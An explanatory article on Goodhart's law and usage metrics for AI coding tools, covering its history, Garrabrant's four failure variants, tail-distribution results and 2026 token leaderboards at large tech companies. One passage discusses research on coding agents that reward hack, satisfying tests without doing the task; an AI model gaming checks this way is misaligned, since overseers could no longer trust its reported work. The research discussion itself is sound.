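# Goodhart's law and usage metrics in developer tooling

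## Usage metrics and Goodhart's law

A usage metric measures how much people use or notice a tool, such as the number of employees who open it each week or the amount of text it processes. Software companies use these metrics to judge AI coding tools and the engineers who work with them, because what the companies care about, useful software delivered for the time and money spent, is much harder to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a metric tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people base decisions on it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. Programmers now cite it when discussing lines of code, pull requests and, most recently, AI usage.

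In an invented but ordinary week, a company's dashboard shows 120 million tokens, eight commits and three pull requests for one engineer. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that AI models read and write and that providers bill for. The engineer's tokens come from a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. A commit is a saved set of changes to a code base, and a pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it. Eight commits is realistic, since *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of eight in an active week among 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains.

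Nearly all of those 120 million tokens were input to the model. At each step, the agent sends the model its context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier results it is working from, and much of this text is repeated from earlier steps. In the median call that Agarwal and colleagues recorded, the agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. At that ratio, the model generated about 300,000 of the engineer's tokens, and the other 119.7 million were input.

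This is the work the engineer did that same week. On Monday and Tuesday, the engineer looked for a fault that made some customers' payments fail at random. The agent repeatedly went through server logs and large parts of the code base, which used 80 million tokens and produced no commit. The cause was a single wrong setting, which the engineer corrected on Wednesday with a one-line commit. On Thursday the engineer renamed things to make the code easier to read, and happened to save the changes in five commits. The last two commits were for a feature that the product team cancelled on Friday. The engineer also spent an afternoon talking a colleague out of building a component the company did not need, which no system recorded.

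The one-line fix was probably worth more than everything else the dashboard counted, but it makes up only an eighth of the commits. Each number on the dashboard is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal, which here is useful software for the time and money spent. If the company attached a bonus, a penalty or a public ranking to one of the numbers, that proxy would also be a target. The engineer's token spend is the 120 million tokens, or the bill for them.

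### From input to value

Executives understandably want to measure individual engineers, since sales staff have quotas and recruiters have positions to fill. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Measuring developer productivity?* describes chief executives and finance chiefs who find it absurd that engineering alone should be exempt. But software tasks lack a common unit like the dollars used to compare sales. *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee et al., 2025) points out that units of work are rarely identical across a team, or even for one person over time, so a change in any count may come from the tasks rather than the person doing them. The paper also separates three ideas that managers often confuse: production is the quantity of output regardless of the resources used, productivity is output relative to those resources, and performance includes quality, dependability and adaptability over time.

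Cycle time, the time between the opening and closing of a task ticket, is a respected but noisy metric. Flournoy and colleagues studied it using 55,619 observations from 11,398 people at 216 organisations during 2022. Consistent with the usual advice, people who coded on more days of the week or merged more pull requests closed tickets somewhat faster. These effects were small compared with the remaining variation, both between people and within the same person from month to month, so one month's average was a poor guide to how fast a person usually closed tickets.

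It helps to lay out the steps between what a company pays for and what it wants.

| Link | What it covers | Common counts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Resources that go into the work | Active users, token spend, tokens saved |
| Activity | Traces that the work leaves behind | Lines of code, commits, pull requests |
| Output | Software that reaches users | Releases |
| Value | What users and the company gain | No direct count; GitHub stars sometimes stand in |

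An active-user count comes even before tokens, since opening a tool only makes its use possible. "Tokens saved" is a claimed reduction in input, which is useful only if the bill falls and the work stays as good. A GitHub star is a user's public bookmark of a code repository, and GitHub displays the total. A person can star a project without ever running it, so a star isn't necessarily evidence of value, even though it comes from outside the company. Token spend doesn't even measure all of the input, because it leaves out engineers' time, which costs more than the tokens, as Agarwal and colleagues note of their data.

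The essay *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* makes the general point that "Activity is not output; output is not value." *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gap between activity and output by combining records of AI use with the public work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and comparing adopters with similar developers before and after adoption. For agents that edit code alongside the developer in real time, the trade publication IT Brew reports the study's results as increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. Treating the increase in lines of code as the gain in shipped software would overstate that gain by a factor of about 37.

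The gain shrank further at the last stage. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They explain that people remain the bottleneck because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that when AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 0.25%. With substitution that weak, extra code piles up waiting for people to deal with it, so the gain can shrink even if no one has inflated a number.

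### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's remark came out of a failure in central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target monetary aggregates, totals of the cash and bank deposits in an economy, to control inflation. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country picked the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen.

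*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) gives a first-hand account of how an equation Goodhart had estimated failed after the Bank of England used it to justify a policy change. The equation, a demand-for-money function, predicted how much money people and firms would hold from their incomes and from interest rates. Goodhart estimated it at the Bank and in 1970 published the finding that it looked quite stable. The Bank used this finding to argue for abolishing direct limits on lending, reasoning that if the demand for money was predictable and responded to interest rates, then interest rates would be enough to control it. The limits were abolished in 1971. Banks then competed for large deposits by offering much better rates, to the point where some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than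 the equation predicted. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed a large part of the growth to the change of regime, and noted that the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, continued to work.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated the pattern as a law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The memoir calls this a "jocular footnote", but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains it with wedding rings. Ring sales might predict births a year or so later. The correlation would be real, but it would depend on the customs of the time. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway.

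Strathern (1997), not Goodhart, wrote the best-known version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, is an anthropologist's account of the audit of British universities and concerns the assessment of people and institutions. One of her examples is the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

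The psychologist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a related law, also in the 1970s or slightly before. In Campbell's version, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his illustrations, taken from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Police under pressure to raise it distorted both the statistic and the administration of justice by giving burglars lighter treatment in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which Skolnick believed they had not committed.

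Only Campbell's statement includes that last step, harm to the work itself, in which more reliance on a measure brings more corruption. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without any bad faith, as it did when British banks were chasing market share. Strathern's is about how informative a measure remains. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that writers have applied Goodhart's name to so many of these ideas that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They sort the failures into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

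Some practitioners would rather speak of Campbell's law than Goodhart's when the subject is developers. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes Cat Hicks, who studies software teams, as saying that "most of the time we mean Campbell's law". Parker agrees in *It Can Only Goodhart Happen*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Honeycomb, because developer productivity is so hard to measure. (The post opens with Strathern's sentence, attributed to Goodhart and dated 1975.) These are opinions, but there is a good argument for them. Goodhart's law presupposes a statistical regularity that can collapse. If an individual's figures are as erratic as Flournoy and colleagues found cycle time to be, a company that starts ranking engineers by such a figure may have no regularity to lose. It can still lose the engineers' time and judgement as they work to raise the figure. Campbell's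 law fits that case better, but it is less helpful when everyone behaves well and the number is misleading anyway.

### Lines of code

Software development had a version of this problem long before AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues describe how lines of code became a productivity measure because they were easy to count. Critics have long complained that the measure penalises expressive languages, in which the same job takes fewer lines, and that it invites padding. Padding requires a programmer who wants a higher score, but the penalty for expressive languages applies even when nobody knows that the manager is counting.

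In the best-known anecdote, Bill Atkinson, an engineer at Apple, filed a weekly report of minus 2,000 lines of code. He had rewritten a graphics routine to be faster and shorter, according to the blog post *Most developer productivity metrics measure the wrong thing*, so the line count recorded his improvement as negative output.

Program size nevertheless survived as a measure because it correlates with effort closely enough to support cost models, which estimate how much labour a project will need from the program's likely size. A large program takes more work to write than a small one whether or not anybody needs it, so size can be a fair guide to cost even though it is a poor guide to value. In terms of the chain, size measures activity, which is connected much more closely to the input that cost models estimate than to the value that productivity scores are meant to capture.

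Even the backward connection depends on how people write programs, just as Steele's ring sales depended on how people marry. The cost models date from a time when a line of code represented a certain amount of human effort. A coding agent can now produce a thousand lines in minutes, so the old ratio of size to effort is unlikely to hold for teams that rely on one.

### Misreading a proxy and corrupting it

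Lines of code failed as a metric in two ways that people often discuss as one. A manager can misread a proxy, taking it to measure something it never did, even when nobody has tried to influence it. Rewarding the proxy corrupts it, because people then change what they do to raise it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, similarly separates two tasks in metric design: bringing the metric closer to the true goal and preventing people from exploiting the remaining gap.

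People can misread a usage metric even when nobody is gaming it. If the invented engineer's manager took Monday's and Tuesday's 80 million tokens as a sign of high output, or the lack of commits on those days as a sign of idleness, either conclusion would be wrong through no fault of the engineer. A company that announces 90% adoption of its AI tools makes the same kind of mistake if it presents the figure as a gain in productivity. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* calls this figure "a procurement outcome" because it shows that people have the tool and open it. A proxy can also become misleading over time if the tools or working habits behind it change and people keep interpreting it the same way.

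A metric starts to become corrupted when people are rewarded for it. According to the same essay, developers who know their commits are being tracked make more and smaller ones, and developers measured by tickets split their tickets. The engineer could as easily have split Thursday's renaming into fifteen commits as five. The reward can be status instead of money, so a public ranking is enough to turn a proxy into a target.

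Even a sound proxy can fail once people are rewarded for raising it. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators of what pupils had learned, as long as teachers were teaching normally for general competence. In an experiment in Texarkana, the test itself had not become any worse, but contractors were paid by the gains in pupils' scores, so they taught the answers to specific questions on the final test.

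The two errors also call for different responses. Keeping a company's token dashboard private removes most of the motive to inflate the figures, but managers can still misread them.

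## Four ways a proxy fails

The director of a hypothetical team of ten engineers counts the pull requests each engineer merges every quarter, and uses this count as a proxy for the useful software that engineer delivers. The average count is 24, with a standard deviation of 8.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes four mechanisms by which a proxy like this can fail, and Manheim and Garrabrant later divided them into subtypes. They call the goal G, the metric M, and whoever acts on the metric the regulator, which here means the director. A regulator can select, for example by promoting engineers whose counts exceed a threshold, or intervene in a way that changes the counts. Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own interventions, and adversarial Goodhart comes from other people with their own aims.

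### Regressional Goodhart

A count of pull requests depends on more than useful work. One engineer's tasks may happen to come in small pieces, while another spends the whole quarter on a single large change. In the simplest model, Manheim and Garrabrant treat all of this as random noise that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve):

M = G + noise

High noise raises M just as high G does, so a director who selects engineers with high counts gets some of each.

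Suppose the noise is independent of G, and that G has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3, on a scale where one unit is four pull requests. The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 4. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, 2 units, which is the team's eight pull requests. The covariance of G and M equals the variance of G, so their correlation is 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5.

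An engineer who merged 40 pull requests is 16 above the average, which is 4 units, or two standard deviations. To estimate this engineer's G, the director multiplies the 4 units by 1/4, the covariance divided by the variance of M. The estimate is 1 unit, or one standard deviation above average on the goal. On average, then, four of the sixteen extra pull requests reflect useful work and the other twelve are noise. This engineer also has about a one in eight chance of delivering less than the average engineer.

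The same thing happens with any good but imperfect predictor. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of height in basketball. Height clearly helps, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA.

If noise is the only fault, the engineer with the highest count is still the director's best choice, because the estimate M/4 rises with M. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The engineer with the top count is therefore on average 0.77 standard deviations above the mean on the goal. A random pick would average zero, and a director who could see G would average 1.54. Garrabrant calls this variant by far the most benign of the four for this reason. The count is worth using as long as the director doesn't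 believe that the top engineer is as far ahead on the goal as on the count.

This argument holds only if the noise is equally large for everyone. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) works through an example with trials of health treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. If a trial's noise also has a standard deviation of 1, a treatment that scores 4 probably has a quality of about 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, even a treatment that scores 10 probably has a quality of only about 1. The highest scores nearly all come from the noisy trials, so someone who picks the ten treatments with the highest scores will pick badly.

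The same could happen in the team if one engineer keeps the product's third-party libraries up to date, a job that can produce a handful of pull requests one quarter and dozens the next. If the noise in this engineer's count has a variance of 15 instead of 3, the director should divide M by 16 instead of 4. A count of 56 then implies a G of 0.5, which is lower than the estimate for the colleague who merged 40. The problem is worse if the director doesn't know whose count is noisy, because a very high count is then evidence of noise. In one of Neyman's versions, where the amount of noise is unknown and varies widely between trials, a score of about 2.8 implies the highest quality, and scores above that imply lower quality.

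### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between proxy and goal holds at ordinary values but fails at extreme ones. Garrabrant's example also comes from basketball. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, had a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. Height fails as a proxy for basketball ability here because the process that made Wadlow so tall was different from the one that makes basketball players tall, not because of noise.

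Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The first is that the regulator's model is too simple. Suppose the value of n pull requests is really n − n²/200, because each pull request also takes up colleagues' time, and takes up more of it as the number of pull requests grows. Between 10 and 40 pull requests, the values run from 9.5 to 32, and a straight line fits them to within about one point. The director would reasonably conclude that each additional pull request adds about 0.75. The line predicts that an engineer who used coding agents to merge 200 pull requests would deliver about 152 points of value, but the true figure is zero. The formula never changed, but the squared term was too small to notice in the range the director had seen.

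The other way is a change of regime, in which different rules apply beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a. If y is lower than x, the goal drops by the difference as soon as the metric passes a. Their example is wind, whose relationship with height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In the team, the change might come at 60 pull requests a quarter, if an engineer can only exceed that number by merging an agent's changes without reading them. The director could in principle have found the squared term with more careful statistics, but no amount of data on engineers who read their changes would show what happens when they stop.

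Extremal Goodhart is distinct from even a severe case of the regressional kind, and Garrabrant shows the difference with a geometric example. Suppose two correlated quantities, M and G, are normally distributed, except that only points inside a large circle are possible. Someone draws more and more points and always keeps the one with the highest M. At first this finds better values of both. After enough draws, the point kept lies at the edge of the circle, where M is as high as it can be and G is zero. The boundary then determines the outcome, and the correlation no longer matters. Without the circle, G would have kept rising with M, only more slowly. Working hours are a boundary of this kind, since an engineer with the highest possible count has no hours left for anything that doesn't raise it.

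### Causal Goodhart

So far the director has only chosen between engineers. Now suppose the director reads that teams with more pull requests deliver more, and tries to raise the team's count. Whether this works depends on why pull requests and delivery were connected. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who takes up basketball to get taller, having noticed that height goes with skill at the sport.

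Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention, each with a small graph in which arrows run from causes to effects.

**Intervening on a shared cause.** A metric can track a goal because the same cause affects both. Clear task descriptions might be such a cause, since engineers who receive them deliver more and also merge more changes. If the director gives everyone equally clear descriptions, both the goal and the count of merged changes may well rise. But the descriptions then no longer explain why one engineer has a higher count than another. If they were the only link between the count and the goal, the remaining differences in count are noise, and promoting people by count is no better than choosing at random.

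**Intervening on an intermediary.** In this case, the goal affects the metric through an intermediate step. For instance, finishing a useful feature leads to a release, and each release involves a few routine pull requests to update version numbers and notes. More useful features therefore lead to more pull requests. If the director orders a release every day, developers will open those routine pull requests every day, whether or not anyone has finished a feature.

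**Manipulating the metric.** The regulator sets the metric directly, so the goal no longer influences it. For example, the director might install a tool that automatically splits each large change into four pull requests, which raises the count without changing the software.

With an intermediary or a manipulated metric, the proxy rises without raising the goal. Failure from a shared cause is less obvious, because the intervention can succeed and still ruin the metric for later use. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that the regulator need not have misunderstood anything. In their example, someone builds windmills where a wind model predicts strong winds. Even if the model is accurate, enough windmills will slow the wind.

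### Adversarial Goodhart

The director's tool for splitting changes is causal Goodhart because the director installed it. If the engineers split their own changes to look busier, that is adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction with a teacher who alters pupils' grades. They treat this as a causal failure only if the teacher is the regulator.

They divide the adversarial cases by where the person's motive comes from. In "adversarial misalignment", the person already has an aim and exploits a metric that the regulator is using anyway. Suppose the director plans to choose the leader of the next project from the top of the list. One engineer wants that job in order to rewrite the product in a favourite programming language, so they volunteer for tasks that come in many small pieces. Those tasks help the engineer change the language only because the director selects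 on the count.

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else raises the metric. The agent looks for options that combine a high X with its own goal. Even weak pressure of this sort can let the agent steer the regulator's choice, because the highest-scoring options are now the ones the agent put there. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how the energy company Enron legally manipulated some electricity markets, which set prices with a known optimisation method, by timing the maintenance of its plants and power lines.

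In a cobra effect, by contrast, the regulator supplies the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more of them than before. In the model, the reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. If the director offers $50 for each merged pull request, an engineer can merge a careless change on Monday and earn another $50 by repairing it on Tuesday. Without the bonus, the engineer would have had no reason to do this.

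Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, in which the agent raises the metric through a cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant. They also describe a non-causal version, in which the agent only selects. For example, an engineer might respond to the bonus by choosing tasks that come in small pieces. The engineer who wanted to lead the project chose the same tasks, so someone looking only at the work could not tell their motives apart.

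### Telling the variants apart

All four variants can leave the director with high counts and disappointing software, so the director needs further observations to tell which one is responsible.

| Variant | What the director can check | Result that points to this variant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Count again next quarter without changing anything | Engineers who merged 40 fall back to about 28 on average |
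| Extremal | Ask colleagues who don't know the counts to rate the work of engineers with very high ones | The ratings fall well below the M/4 estimate, although it still fits ordinary counts |
| Causal | Compare engineers who reached 32 on their own with engineers whom a new policy moved from 24 to 32 | Only the engineers who got there on their own deliver more |
| Adversarial | Compare the weeks before and after the engineers learned what the director does with the count | Work habits change at that point, mostly among those with something to gain |

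The 28 comes from the model, in which the engineer's estimated G is 1 unit, or four pull requests above the average of 24, and new noise averages zero. But this check only catches noise that changes from quarter to quarter. An engineer whose job always comes in small pieces will have a high count every time. To detect that, the director needs a second measure whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Garrabrant also recommends such a measure for estimating how good the selected option really is.

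Garrabrant also observes that causal Goodhart disappears when the regulator only selects cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them, which provides a check for this variant. Causal and adversarial failures can look identical on the dashboard, with a rising count and flat delivery. They differ in who acted, so the director may have to ask people what they changed and why. To distinguish a cobra effect from adversarial misalignment, the director could withdraw the bonus but keep choosing project leaders by count. The engineer who was creating faults would stop, and the one with the favourite language would continue.

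Diagnosing the failure is harder in practice because the variants often occur together and ten engineers are a very small sample. A bonus can lead engineers to split their work, which is adversarial, and push counts into a range where nobody reads the changes, which is extremal. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 and the sample showed exactly that, the usual 95% interval for ten engineers would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. A director with one team could not rule out that the count is worthless, let alone work out why.

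### How hard to select

The estimate M/4 holds however high the count is, because the model uses normal distributions. With other distributions, the director's selectivity can matter a great deal. This depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it (Thomas and Kwa, 2023, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*). A power law has a heavy tail, in which doubling the value always divides its probability by roughly the same factor, so enormous values are far more common than in a normal distribution.

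El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy, and calculate how G changes as selection narrows to the highest values of M. They assume the discrepancy is independent of G, except in one worst case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Are they independent? | Average goal of those selected, as selection gets stricter |
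|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Yes | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Yes | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Yes | Rises, then falls back to the average of the whole group |
| Exponential | Power law | No, it tends to be largest where the goal is low | Falls towards the lowest possible value |

The team is an example of the first row. Imagine a company with many thousands of such engineers. Among those whose counts are at least two standard deviations above average, the correlation between G and M is only about 0.19, down from 0.5, because their counts don't differ much. Their average G is still about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the company set a higher threshold, average G would rise further while the correlation shrank towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign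 Goodhart.

For the normal case, they also give a formula that allows G and the discrepancy to be related. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, the average G above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With the team's values of 1, 3 and 0, this is m/4 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for cases where G varies more than the discrepancy, which is not true of the team, but G rises exactly when a + c is positive. Suppose that the engineers who deliver most tend to put their work into a few large pull requests, so that c is −1.5. The multiplier is then −0.5, and choosing engineers with higher counts means choosing worse engineers. No Goodhart effect is needed to explain this, since the count would have been misleading from the start.

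In the third row, raising the threshold eventually stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let G lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and give the discrepancy an exponential distribution. If an exponential quantity has exceeded some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value was. Once the threshold is above 1, the highest value G can take, raising it further cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion. The mix of good and bad candidates among those who pass stays the same, so the director would have fewer winners but not better ones.

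A power-law discrepancy is worse because its expected excess over a threshold grows with the threshold. Candidates with a low G need a larger discrepancy to be selected, and those that get it overshoot by more on average. Among the selected candidates, the highest values of M therefore tend to belong to those with lower G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law. They suggest, as a rough limit, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 48%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. The approximation is meant for close proxies, so it gives no usable limit at the team's correlation of 0.5, where the formula yields 173%.

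The limit is also far less strict when the goal has a power-law distribution too. In one of their examples, where the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the harmful effect appears only when someone selects about one candidate in four million. So the same heavy-tailed error can matter immediately or hardly ever, depending on how much the candidates' actual value varies.

As long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, even the strictest selection can't leave the director worse off than choosing at random. An engineer with a higher G needs less luck to reach any given threshold, so reaching it is never evidence of a low G. Thomas and Kwa call it "catastrophic" when selection ends up back at the average. A reader objected in the comments that being no worse off than at the start isn't very bad, and they replied that they meant losing everything gained, not a global catastrophe.

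Without independence, there is no such floor. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies occur where G is low, and the average value of G falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. They call only this outcome "strong", so the term means different things in the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that G can even fall without limit if the worst options have the heaviest tails. They also simulate a content recommendation algorithm whose metric underestimates how addictive the content is. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but of 100,000 candidate settings, the one that scored highest on the metric scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They chose the numbers, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

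Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the independence assumption does not hold in real life. One commenter argued that it is implausible in exactly the cases people worry about, because proxies usually fail by behaving differently in unfamiliar conditions, not by adding the same noise everywhere. The evidence on tails is also limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that heavy tails are common in many other applications. A usage metric like token spend seems a likely candidate for heavy tails, since an agent can consume tokens all night, whereas an engineer can work only so many hours.

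Another limit on applying these results to companies is that they all treat optimisation as selection from values that already exist, as when a director chooses from last quarter's counts. A director who announces a bonus changes the values themselves, and the theorems don't cover how far the engineers will go to earn the bonus.

### Criticism of the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's post, raises three objections: the adversarial category is very broad, it is defined in terms of agents while the others are defined in terms of statistics, and regressional Goodhart may not be Goodhart's law at all.

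The adversarial category is too broad. It covers the engineer who picks small tasks, the engineer who plants faults, and anyone who reports false numbers. *Some Comments* proposes finer distinctions. One concerns badly shaped incentives. If the bonus were paid only to engineers who merge at least 30 pull requests, an engineer with 29 would have a strong reason to split one, while an engineer with 31 would have none. Another distinction separates changing the work from corrupting the information. Executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, who received bonuses for reporting higher earnings, corrupted the information when they inflated their earnings statements.

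Manheim replied to the post that the joint paper had already described this category as less clear than the others, and pointed to the work on multiparty dynamics, in which Manheim lists five kinds of failure among several agents. Not all of them are hostile. In "accidental steering", agents together push a system past a point that none of them could reach alone. Suppose the team's reviewers can handle 280 pull requests a quarter and the ten engineers currently merge 240. Any one engineer could merge six more without trouble, but if all ten do so, the total is 300 and the reviewers start approving changes without reading them. It would be misleading to call this adversarial, because nobody wanted to exploit anything. But a director who looked for extremal Goodhart only in individual counts would also miss it, because every engineer's count is still ordinary.

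Manheim's reply also answers the complaint about mixed definitions. Manheim argues that failures involving several agents are always one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. The joint paper similarly explains that an agent can create an extremal failure, worsen a regressional one or intervene causally. On this view, "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the link between metric and goal breaks, while "adversarial" describes who broke it. A complete diagnosis needs both, and the categories can be expected to overlap. The critic had largely dropped this objection anyway, having concluded that no single formalism is likely to fit.

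The objection to regressional Goodhart is the strongest of the three. If noise is the metric's only fault, selecting on the metric doesn't make it any worse. The director's estimate of M/4 was right last year and still is. Goodhart's wording requires a collapse, and there hasn't been one. The correlation does shrink among the selected engineers, but that would happen in any group whose members have similar counts.

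Goodhart's own account supports the critic. In the memoir *Goodhart's law*, the core idea is that when the authorities change how they exercise control, the people they control change their behaviour, because they now have a reason to meet the target. In Steele's wedding ring example, people's response to a policy also breaks a real correlation. Even Garrabrant regards the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind the original law.

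Regressional Goodhart is probably not what Goodhart meant, but it is worth keeping in the list because people constantly make the mistake it describes and need a name for it. *Some Comments* concedes that the way a proxy and its goal diverge at the extremes is unintuitive. A director who sees an engineer two standard deviations ahead on a usage metric and pays them accordingly has misread the proxy, even though nobody has corrupted it.

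Goodhart's memoir also describes a failure that has no obvious place in the taxonomy. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the regulator wants to achieve the goal, but a director who has promised the board more pull requests may be content to see engineers splitting them. The taxonomy could cover this case by treating the board as the regulator and the director as another agent, but a company would then have to ask, for every metric, who in the hierarchy wants it to be accurate.

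The labels are also hard to apply consistently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the taxonomy to coding agents that satisfy a test without doing the task, and defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under pressure. Its example is an agent told to make code fast, which optimises so hard that the code becomes impossible to maintain. By Garrabrant's definitions that is closer to extremal Goodhart, since the link between speed and quality held under normal effort and broke only under hard optimisation. The paper's definition of causal Goodhart covers common causes but not causal chains. A reader told that a metric suffers from "regressional Goodhart" needs to know which definition is meant, because the highest scorer remains the best choice under Garrabrant's definition but may not under the paper's.

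## Token leaderboards and spending targets

In early 2026, several large technology companies began to treat tokens much as the hypothetical director treated pull requests. Leaderboards ranked their staff by how many tokens their AI tools consumed, and at least one company set a minimum. Some engineers responded by "tokenmaxxing", or consuming tokens to raise their usage figures whether or not the work needed them.

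Evidence for the main events comes from company statements and internal documents. Accounts of what engineers did and why come mostly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### From leaderboards to budgets

In 2025, Meta's personnel chief told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026 (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). An employee later built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

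These employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to figures from the news site The Information that Gergely repeats in *The Pulse*. That is about 700 million each, or 165 million a week, which is not far above the invented engineer's 120 million. The top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average, or roughly 108,000 tokens per second over the 30 days. Gergely puts the total cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and thinks it could still exceed $100 million after discounts. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses to price the top user's consumption, the total would be about $300 million.

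Meta's leaderboard came down in April, two days after The Information revealed it. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash, but Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. The closing notice gave the leak of the leaderboard's data as the reason and did not mention waste.

Microsoft had run a similar dashboard since January to encourage experiments with AI. Salesforce went further by setting minimum spending targets. An engineer there told Gergely that the monthly minimums were $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, both coding tools, and that a desktop widget showed each engineer's spending beside them, updated every 15 minutes. Engineers could also look up any colleague's spending on a web page. Salesforce had monthly maximums too, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had just removed them.

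Some executives recommended spending far more than these minimums. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. That is about $21,000 a month, over 120 times the Salesforce minimum. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so Huang had a commercial interest in higher token use.

In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to show managers more AI use (carried in Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools*, 2026). The same month, Amazon closed Kirorank, a leaderboard that employees had built to score one another's activity on the company's coding tool, Kiro. Amazon said the project had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption, but employees told 404 Media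 they suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, partly confirmed this. He told staff that padding had pushed up costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to the Financial Times, as relayed in Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

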